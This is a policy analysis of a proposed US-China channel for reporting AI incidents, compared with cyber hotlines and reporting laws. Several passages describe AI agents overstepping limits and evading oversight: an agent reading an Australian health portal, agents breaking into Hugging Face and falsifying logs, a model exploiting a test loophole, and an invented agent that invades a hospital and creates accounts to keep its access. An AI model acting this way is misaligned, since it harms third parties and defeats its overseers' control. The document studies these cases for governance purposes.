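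But a line can correct a misunderstanding only if there is one. In 2016 the Americans thought they knew what Russia was doing, and the Senate committee's findings suggest that they were largely right. Moscow's denial corrected nothing because the operation was deliberate. The nuclear hotline had an easier task because neither side wanted an accidental war, whereas a state that is hacking its rival on purpose does not want to clear the matter up. A cyber line would be most useful after a convincing false-flag attack, but nobody knows how well the 2013 links would have worked in that case.

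Dembosky says that without some trust between the two countries, "it's going to result in failure", however many hotlines they set up. Russia's envoy disputed nearly everything else that American officials had said about 2016, but agreed with Dembosky, Daniel and Painter that emergency lines are not enough without regular talks between the people who run them. The envoy had an interest in saying so, because Moscow wanted the working group back. Still, the two sides rarely name the same weakness. In 2014, governments gave up those regular talks first.

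## What channels for sharing AI incidents exist in 2026?

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but there were no reports that it had opened. Domestic reporting is further along. The European Union, California and New York have laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents to an authority, and China requires fast reporting of cyber incidents in general. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, offers a common form for describing AI incidents, and about ten governments have linked their AI testing institutes. None of this requires the United States and China to warn each other.

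### From proposal to agreement

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In early September, Chen (2026) described the planned meeting in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* as the first official one devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the U.S. side.

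On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that Chinese state media mentioned only "issues relating to AI". The White House announced the agreement five days later. That speed helps to explain why the published text is so short, though officials may have started preparing it before the meeting.

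### The two texts

The American and Chinese governments each described the channel in a single sentence. The American sentence is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese State Council's.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
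|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "Established" | Agreed, to be established |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The differences are small. An October meeting would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both governments called the November session the "next" exchange, so they presumably counted the September talks as the first. In the American text, the dialogue already existed, but the two countries still had to set up the channel.

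According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Neither text explains "incident", which is the more important term.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work is separate from the AI channel. If an AI system misbehaved aboard a warship, officials would have to decide which of the two lines to use, and they have published no guidance on how to choose.

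### Bessent's description

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Treasury released the prepared text the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

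EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, in Bessent's account, each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving *its own* models. If OpenAI lost control of an agent, for example, Washington would warn Beijing. In most of the cyber arrangements, by contrast, the victim writes first, usually to ask about a server in the other country. A victim could presumably use the AI channel too, since nothing in the two texts rules it out.

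VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites three people briefed on the preparations, who told Reuters that the notification mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. This was in mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement. The delay is not remarkable, since the 2015 cyber hotline took eleven months to become operational.

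### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough.

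On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the same day that the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks.

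It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The two presidents discussed AI that month, so either government could claim that it did. But neither government appears to have published an account of officials meeting under the dialogue's name, and neither has said that the channel is open. The presidents planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Trigger, office and time to answer

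Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and it was still unclear on the eve of Shenzhen. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. These would call for quite different messages. A company whose model has been stolen may suspect the government that would receive the warning. A market crash would be public within minutes, so the useful part of a message would be the cause, which the sender might not know yet.

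No public text says which of several possible government bodies would run the channel. Bessent and He, who negotiated it, are both mainly responsible for economic policy, and neither the US Treasury nor a Chinese vice premier's office is an obvious place to station engineers overnight. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an earlier round of AI talks in which the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while China's science ministry, internet regulator and industry ministry attended in support.

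Until someone is assigned to handle warnings, they have to go through a few very senior officials. A Chinese engineer who notices at three in the morning that an AI agent has escaped would have to reach someone who can contact He Lifeng, who would then have to contact Scott Bessent.

Neither text sets a deadline for replying or even uses the word "timely", as the 2015 cyber agreement did. Bessent's "prompt" describes the warning, not the reply. EconoTimes adds that the public statements don't specify what should happen after an alert. The recipient might owe an acknowledgement, an answer, an offer of help or nothing.

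The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by The Straits Times, that if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how the first government would assure the second that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

### Who has to tell the government?

Governments can share only the incidents they know about, and most advanced models belong to private companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring the big AI companies to report serious incidents. Some such rules exist, but lawmakers wrote them for other purposes.

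| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Company that supplies the system | Death or serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | National market authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
| EU code of practice, most capable general models | Developers that signed | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
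| California, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers | Similar incidents | Office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| China, since November 2025 | Network operators | Larger cyber incidents of any kind | Police and sector regulator, or the internet regulator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

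**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps to run a power grid. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July. The other has applied since August 2025 and covers the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

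The code of practice translates that phrase into deadlines in days. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the law. The deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report can be limited to the dates, the harm and what the developer knows about its model's role. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Of the rules in the table, these come closest to what an international channel would need, because they cover break-ins as well as deaths and allow the first report to be incomplete.

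**The American states.** California's law, known as SB 53, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning roughly more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars of damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured;
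- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Three of the four apply only if serious harm has happened. The law probably would not cover an agent that strays into a foreign ministry's network, reads some files and leaves, although Triolo expected the channel to carry this kind of event.

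The reports also go to a state office, not to the federal officials who conduct diplomacy. California's emergency office may forward a report to the federal government, after considering trade secrets and national security, but it doesn't have to. Congress does not appear to have enacted an equivalent reporting duty. A Treasury official therefore has no guarantee of hearing about an American incident from the state or the company, and might learn of it only from the press.

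**China.** The State Council's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks that officials should prepare for, but it is addressed to government and sets no deadline for AI companies. Their deadlines come from the internet regulator's rules on reporting cyber incidents. These deadlines are much shorter than any in Europe or America, but they apply only to incidents above a certain size, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that runs a chatbot must also report illegal content it finds in the model's output.

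The Chinese cyber rules require the operator of the affected network to report an incident, while the European and American rules put that duty on the model's developer. So if an American agent broke into a large Chinese hospital system, the Chinese government could know within hours that something was wrong, but the U.S. government might not learn for days or weeks that the agent was American. If a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital, the developer in China would have no clear duty under these rules to tell anyone, since its own network would be working normally.

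### How fast the 2026 incidents came out

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government health data portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

Judging by the months given, 72 to 101 days passed between the access and the report to the government. OpenAI was unaware of the access for 32 to 91 of those days, then took 10 to 40 days to report it. No deadline in the table would have applied to the first delay, which was probably the longer one, because those deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident or determines that one occurred. The second delay exceeded the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, if that limit applied, and would have met a 15-day limit only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August.

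Probably none of these rules applied. Nobody was hurt, so California's definitions do not obviously fit, and New York's law had not taken effect. Even if the European code covered the case, the company would have reported to the EU, not to the Australian government. The company told the Australian government about the incident without a treaty or hotline. That worked, though late, between a company and a friendly government. An American company that discovered the same thing on a Chinese portal would have to consider export controls, lawsuits and the US government's reaction before it wrote to the Chinese government.

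The break-in at Hugging Face came out much faster. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, together with *Fortune*'s coverage, gives this sequence:

- **11–13 July:** The agents attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in publicly.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its report, on the same day as two outside research groups, METR and Redwood.

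Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. For four days, the public knew of a serious intrusion that OpenAI had not yet connected with its own test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly because it is a technology company with its own security staff, but a regional health service might not have. The code's five-day limit, counted from when OpenAI made the connection, would have run out on 25 July, and a full explanation took another month.

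If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, those four days would have been the dangerous period. The US government could not have sent the kind of warning Bessent described, because it would not have known about the incident until OpenAI checked its own logs. Only a message from the Chinese side, asking whether anyone in America recognised the traffic, could have shortened the wait. Computer emergency teams already send such questions by e-mail.

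### The OECD's common form

The OECD has worked on making countries' descriptions of AI incidents comparable. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't is an AI *hazard*. California's law largely excludes hazards. Reports of hazards would be more useful in a warning channel, because a warning helps most before harm has happened.

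In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. The fields cover what happened, how serious it was, who was harmed, and what kind of system and task were involved. The framework is based partly on the OECD's product recall portal, which lists faulty toys and cars from many countries in one format.

The form doesn't specify a recipient or a deadline. Governments may adopt it in their own laws, but they don't promise to send completed forms to each other. The OECD also runs a public monitor of incidents, which is useful for studying trends but draws only on news reports. The Australian case could not have appeared there in August, when OpenAI was probably the only party that knew about it.

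China is not a member of the OECD, but it endorsed the G20's 2019 AI principles, which are largely based on the OECD's. A Chinese official could therefore use the OECD's form with little embarrassment if it had another name. A shared form would save the two governments some work in deciding what a notice should contain, but they would still have to agree on when to send one.

### The network of AI institutes

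Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2024 these two and their counterparts formed an international network in San Francisco. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety institutes" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

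The members run joint tests, such as giving the same model the same tasks in several languages to see whether their results agree. They do not operate a duty desk, and the network has no published procedure for passing on an incident. But the network gives engineers in ten administrations a reason to know each other, much as FIRST's conferences do for emergency teams. An Australian official who wanted to understand what an OpenAI agent had done could call an American colleague who had tested the model.

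China is outside this network as well. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese universities and research bodies formed in early 2025, partly to deal with foreign institutes. Bessent expected an exchange with Beijing on testing methods, among other subjects, so the American institute and the Chinese association may take part in the same talks. Triolo suggested that the technical staff for an incident channel could work from existing safety institutions. The American institute currently cannot require companies to report incidents, and it seems the Chinese association cannot either.

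## What does the cyber record predict for sharing AI incidents?

If AI incidents follow the pattern of cyber incidents, the United States and China will name contacts within a year or two, test them, and seldom use them in a real incident. Disputes over who was responsible should matter less when a government reports a failure of its own country's AI system, because it isn't accusing anyone. Fear of giving away secrets should matter more, since a useful AI report describes what a company's newest model can do. Distrust will probably do the same damage it did to cyber cooperation, and the two governments have made that easier by placing their AI talks inside their trade talks.

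### Is an admission easier to believe than a denial?

A bare denial of hacking gives the accuser almost no information. But if Washington told Beijing that an American system had got out of control, as in the warning Bessent described, nobody would have to prove which country the intrusion came from. The developer may also hold records that a hacking victim never sees, such as the instructions its staff gave the agent and the commands the agent ran.

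The recipient of an incident report still has to believe that the incident was an accident. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that a government could easily mistake an unintended AI-enabled cyber action for a hostile one, with little time or information to tell the difference. A spy agency whose AI agent has been detected also has a strong incentive to claim that it was a runaway test.

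The timing of an accident notice therefore matters. Suppose officials in Beijing think there is an even chance that an intrusion was deliberate. Governments often don't hear about their own accidents right away, so suppose also that a country gives notice before anyone complains 40% of the time after an accident and 5% of the time after a deliberate attack. An early notice then lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to about 11%, or 5 in 45. Once the victim has complained in public, attackers will also want to claim an accident. If 60% of attackers and 90% of countries that had an accident now do so, the estimate falls only to 40%. The rates are guesses, but an early admission will be more convincing as long as making one hurts an attacker more than it hurts an honest government.

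The more reliably honest governments give early notice, the more a government's silence suggests guilt. With the rates above, hearing nothing raises the estimated probability of guilt from 50% to about 61%. If honest governments gave early notice 95% of the time, silence would raise it to 95%. A government that can't count on its own companies to report to it may therefore prefer not to make early notice a habit.

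The developer's records are limited as evidence because they can be false or missing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had falsified logs, so even an honest company could pass on false ones. The developer also has records only when it runs the model itself. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, that almost all Chinese models are open source and that users can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. If somebody in a third country downloads a Chinese model and it breaks into an American bank, the developer will have no logs to send, and Beijing may know no more than Washington does.

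When the subject is theft or sabotage, an AI channel will have the same trouble as the cyber ones. Such disputes have already reached AI. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of "malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. They said this was done "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. One of the three agencies was CISA, which houses the American emergency response team. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) explains that to settle such a dispute, the two countries would have to agree on what counts as improper copying and how to gather evidence of it. China has made accusations too. Xiao recounts that its national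 vulnerability database reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally.

### What does a notice give away?

A request from one computer emergency team to another may contain only an internet address and a time. A useful notice about an AI incident contains more. Reporting that an agent found an unknown flaw in a hospital's software in forty minutes shows the recipient how good the model is. Explaining why nobody stopped the agent reveals which safeguard failed and how the company runs its tests.

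American companies and officials already restrict access to AI models that could be used for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding software flaws, and let selected organisations use it to repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander note that no Chinese institution was among those organisations and that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and, for a time, to a version with added safeguards. Officials who won't let Chinese organisations use such a model to defend themselves are unlikely to explain to Beijing how a similar model broke into a system.

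A weakness in a model is also harder to repair than a flaw in ordinary software. Suppose a certain way of phrasing a request makes a model ignore its safeguards. The developer can block that wording within hours, but a slightly different one may still work, and retraining the model can take weeks without a guarantee of success. The developer also can't change copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A warning that reveals the weakness can therefore help attackers for longer. Under the disclosure threshold worked out for software flaws, governments should share fewer model weaknesses than software flaws.

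Sharing could still help, because the same trick may work on models built by rivals. A Chinese company that learned of it could protect its own users, and Americans would face fewer criminals using unlocked Chinese models. But to get that benefit, the US government would have to tell a rival how to unlock an American model.

Rivals can still cooperate on how to protect sensitive information and report incidents. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests common technical standards for securing model weights, which countries could develop without revealing the weights or any company's precautions. Such a standard would not determine what goes into a particular incident notice. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when tension rises, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

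### Could a quarrel over chips close the line?

China did not answer calls on the presidential hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after the Hainan collision two years later, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the AI policy institute IAPS. The separate defence line is slow even when it works, because either side must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. An AI agent that spreads by itself would have moved to other systems by then.

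AI talks have already run into the dispute over chips. In Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. But Beijing chose its own delegation, so a better choice of delegates would have helped only if Beijing had wanted a technical conversation.

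The US and China now hold their AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. The first round took place in September under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They prepared the next round, set for 27 November, in the same framework, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. AI is therefore on the agenda of officials who meet often and whom both presidents trust. But if either side walks out over chips or tariffs, the AI dialogue may stop too, as the US–Russian cyber group did in 2014 when the larger commission it belonged to ended.

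November was a small test of whether the United States and China would keep cooperating during a dispute over chips. On the 16th the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times. Beijing threatened countermeasures, yet three days later China's account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. In the same week, officers from both countries held their annual talks on safety at sea, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). On the 24th China also extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States.

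So a chip dispute doesn't automatically end technical talks, but this one was a mild test. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* explains that Xi was relying on his rapport with Trump and wanted calm before a leadership congress next year. Neither government had announced that the AI line was open, so Beijing may have had no line to close. A crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test, and in 2022 China responded to one by cancelling military talks.

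### An invented case: the agent in the hospital

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing how well its newest agent can break into computers. The agent is meant to attack only dummy machines, but someone has misconfigured a network filter. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday in July, Chengdu time (11 a.m. Monday in San Francisco), the agent enters a Chengdu hospital's network through remote-access software, looking for spare computing power to finish its task. At 6:30, the archive that stores the hospital's scans stops working and surgeons start postponing operations.

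The hospital is the first to notice that something is wrong. If the incident is large enough to trigger China's four-hour reporting deadline, officials know by 10.30 a.m. Engineers trace the traffic to a rented server in Oregon.

It is now Monday evening in San Francisco, and perhaps no American knows about the problem. The company's staff may see it in their records the next morning, or they may need a week, as OpenAI did in July. No federal law specifically requires them to tell Washington, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. California's fifteen-day rule would apply if a patient died or was injured, but that report goes to the state. An American nuclear power plant must notify its regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025),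 which proposes a similar duty for AI developers.

The first message would therefore probably be a question from China. The Chinese emergency team might write to CISA or the server's owner to ask who is using the server. The owner would identify its customer, the AI company would check its records and switch the agent off, and someone would call an official in Washington. The American government could send the kind of notice Bessent had in mind only after these steps. The table shows what that notice might contain.

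| Line in the American notice | What it also gives away | What Beijing can check |
|---|---|---|
| One of our companies' systems entered this network at 2 a.m. on Tuesday | Very little | All of it, in the hospital's logs |
| It was an AI agent in a test, and nobody chose the hospital | That the company failed to contain it | Nothing, without the company's records |
| It got in through this flaw in the remote-access software | What the agent can find, and the flaw itself if it is new | All of it |
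| The company had switched off some safeguards for the test | How the company tests, and what the model does without them | Nothing |
| It copied a file of staff passwords, which the company has deleted | That Americans held the passwords | The copying, but not the deletion |
| The company stopped it at 1 a.m. on Wednesday | How long it ran before anyone stopped it: 23 hours | That the traffic ended, but not that no other copy is running |
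| Delete these two accounts, which it created | How it tried to keep its access | All of it |

Beijing can check nearly everything that happened in Chengdu, including the times, the flaw and the two accounts, which would help the hospital reopen its archive. The lines about the test would help a worried official believe the incident was an accident, but he has to take them on trust because Beijing can check almost nothing that happened in San Francisco.

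An American lawyer would probably cut the sentence on safeguards. An intelligence official might want to keep the flaw secret if it was new, and suggest that the hospital restrict remote access instead. That would leave an apology with times and two account names, which would still be worth sending because it would help the hospital restore its scans sooner. Beijing would have to judge the motive from the agent's behaviour. An intruder that targeted idle processors and ignored the patient files doesn't look much like a spy, though a clever spy could behave that way deliberately.

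### The same intrusion, run by a state

If an American intelligence agency had instead been running the agent to read the medical file of a general being treated at the hospital, and the agent had stopped the archive by mistake, the hospital's logs might look much the same, at least in the first hours.

The agency that knows what happened has the strongest reason to hide it, and it belongs to the government that would send the notice. A truthful notice would mean admitting to spying. The AI company may be unable to report the incident instead, because it may have sold the agency a model without knowing what the agency used it for.

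The government could stay silent, or it could send the notice in the table word for word and falsely blame a test. Beijing could not disprove the lines about San Francisco, so the lie might work once. If a leak or a defector later exposed it, Beijing would trust honest notices less. The earlier calculation assumed that attackers give early notice 5% of the time. If Beijing came to believe the figure was 30%, an early notice would lower its estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to only about 43%, or 30 in 70.

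Karson and Koh would keep "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" out of the channel and handle them elsewhere. That is sensible once both sides know what kind of incident they are dealing with. But on Tuesday morning in Chengdu nobody knows yet, and the officials there would use the channel to find out and get an answer they could not rely on.

After the change, the agency can still switch the agent off and say nothing, and the American emergency team can still pass on the two account names without explaining where it got them. The hospital gets nearly the same help as before, but Beijing doesn't learn why the intrusion happened.

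### Where the comparison with cyber incidents is weak

**There are few developers.** Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an official could keep telephone numbers for all of them, which no emergency team can do for the owners of the world's servers. This only works for the leading companies, since China has nearly a thousand large language models, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Having so few leading developers also makes it harder to hide which one a notice is about. A hijacked server could belong to anyone, but a notice about a very capable American agent could concern only three or four firms, each with competitors and investors who would want to identify the one involved. Grave failures may also be too rare to give the people at each end any practice, whereas Asian emergency teams posted hundreds of items a month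 on their platform.

**Private companies own the models and the knowledge.** Companies and universities understand the risks, but governments have the power to manage a crisis, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Private firms own most computer networks too, so the difference from cyber incidents is one of degree, though still large. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord AI companies signed at the White House in September requires no reports to regulators. They put the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at 15 million dollars a year, against almost 90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and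 others, so a notice could be delayed at several agencies.

**AI has no long-established community of response teams.** Engineers formed FIRST in 1990, 23 years before the OSCE states agreed on their first cyber measures. Puscas's UNIDIR study, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that many technicians saw the diplomats' measures as a rebranding of standards they already had. Diplomats working on AI have far fewer existing standards to draw on. Workshop proceedings from 2023, also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report that participants suggested an AI response body modelled on the computer emergency teams. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes AI failures and the lessons from them as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all".

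There are hints that companies could provide a substitute. Xiao says that a Chinese open-source model, made by Z.ai, helped contain the agents at Hugging Face, though this isn't evidence that Chinese engineers were in contact with the victims. Puscas describes how satellite companies, with their own investments to protect, wrote best practices while governments were stuck in talks on space security. AI companies could do the same, and the Korea Times column argues for direct channels between American and Chinese companies and researchers.

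The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent than cyber for states reporting their own runaway AI agents. Under the convention, states fill in forms about their own laboratories and about disease outbreaks. These forms resemble such reports more than complaints about foreign servers do. Puscas finds that states have submitted them rarely and inconsistently. Some lack trained staff, but she names unwillingness as the bigger problem. Even cooperative states have sent wrong information because their agencies failed to coordinate.

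### A hopeful reading and a sceptical one

The best reason to hope that governments will share AI incidents is that neither side wants an AI agent to escape. In this respect, an escape is more like an accidental missile launch than a hacking campaign, which somebody wants to continue. The cyber channels also worked best when neither government was a suspect, as in the Russian ransomware arrests and the routine work of computer emergency teams.

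China's interest has grown as well. In 2024 its delegates called the worry about losing control of AI academic, but a safety framework that Beijing published in September 2026 warns that AI could develop beyond human control. The Korea Times reports that, according to a US security firm, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model exploited a loophole in its test environment. The two sides also don't have to finish defining an "incident" first, because states agreed on measures for outer space without defining a space weapon.

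Sceptics can point out that in the published uses of the OSCE's network and the US–Russian link, governments warned, asked, accused and denied, but none reported an intrusion that its own side had caused. Admissions of AI incidents would also be one-sided at first. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough yet to run into the risks that worry American companies. If it isn't, Washington would report most of the incidents, and members of Congress could object. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

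The hopeful reading is persuasive about what the governments want, but they are likely to behave as the sceptical reading predicts. Both readings are consistent with a channel that governments use to ask questions and to request that something be switched off, but where they rarely admit to an incident before a company has disclosed it publicly.

The evidence is too thin to estimate how few AI incidents rivals would share. In the four clearest cases since 2016 in which two rivals had a communication line and a grave incident, governments exchanged information twice (over the American election and over ransomware), apparently sent nothing over NotPetya, and refused a call over the balloon. If these cases were independent, two out of four would be consistent with a true rate of sharing anywhere from about 7% to 93%. But three of them involve the same two countries, so they are not independent,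 and the count omits any successful exchange that stayed secret.

### Five predictions

The record still supports some predictions. Those below cover only what governments will confirm in public, because outsiders cannot check the rest.

| Prediction | Basis in the cyber record | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments name an office and test the line by the end of 2027, but confirm no notice of a real incident in its first two years | The 2015 hotline took eleven months to open, and neither side has published an account of a call | No named office by then, or a confirmed notice within two years of opening |
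| The first real message is a question from the country whose network was hit | Victims usually write first, and developers have been slow to recognise their own agents | A government reports its own country's system before the victim asks |
| Notices give times, addresses and steps taken, but no model weakness that still works | States share remedies more readily than unrepaired flaws | Either side confirms that it passed on such a weakness |
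| In the next serious political break, scheduled AI talks stop before the emergency contact does | Washington ended the cyber talks with Moscow in 2014 but kept the links | The contact goes first, or the talks continue through a break that halts military talks |
| A government that blames the other for a state-run AI attack does so publicly, without showing that it asked first | No public proof that accusers raised the specific charge privately beforehand | An accuser publishes the date of its earlier inquiry |

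The third prediction is the safest because it follows from what each side stands to lose and would hold even if relations improved. The fourth is the least certain because it is based on American behaviour towards Russia, and China has at times done the opposite by leaving emergency calls unanswered.

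## Which proposed designs for an AI incident channel fit the cyber record?

The cyber record best supports the simplest design, in which two named offices exchange technical facts over a line they test often. Nearly every published proposal includes some version of this. The proposals differ on what to add, such as shared definitions, reporting laws, a role for companies and a place to discuss blame. Only one or two cyber cases are relevant to each of these choices, so the record can usually show only that something has worked or failed once.

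### What the authors propose

An early proposal came from a workshop that OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, hosted in 2023. Participants from AI companies, government and universities listed crisis hotlines and incident sharing among the measures that could keep AI from causing a conflict. The workshop proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, record that participants could not settle which model behaviours count as an incident, or why anyone would agree to share one. They also left out cyber risks because the UN experts and others were already dealing with them.

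*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) proposes an AI agreement similar to one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to announce certain missile launches in advance. The AI agreement would use a new hotline or the existing ones. For instance, if an American drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, US officers would tell the Chinese military that its actions were unintended. The agreement could also require advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. When Ruhl wrote, a Biden order required American companies to tell the US government about their largest training runs. Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the requirement to give notice of training runs would now be harder to carry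 out.

Karson and Koh published the most detailed design for a notification line after the Beijing summit of May 2026, and they call it provisional. They propose a voluntary channel through which civilian agencies in the United States and China would share technical information about incidents. The State Department could host the American side, with engineers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry could work with the country's internet regulator. A three-tier framework would govern when and how officials use the line.

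Their post does not spell out the tiers, but it draws on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The Forum is an association of leading AI companies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the American standards institute, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange of safety knowledge in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body about a particular event. The tiers probably run in the same order, from routine exchange to help in an emergency.

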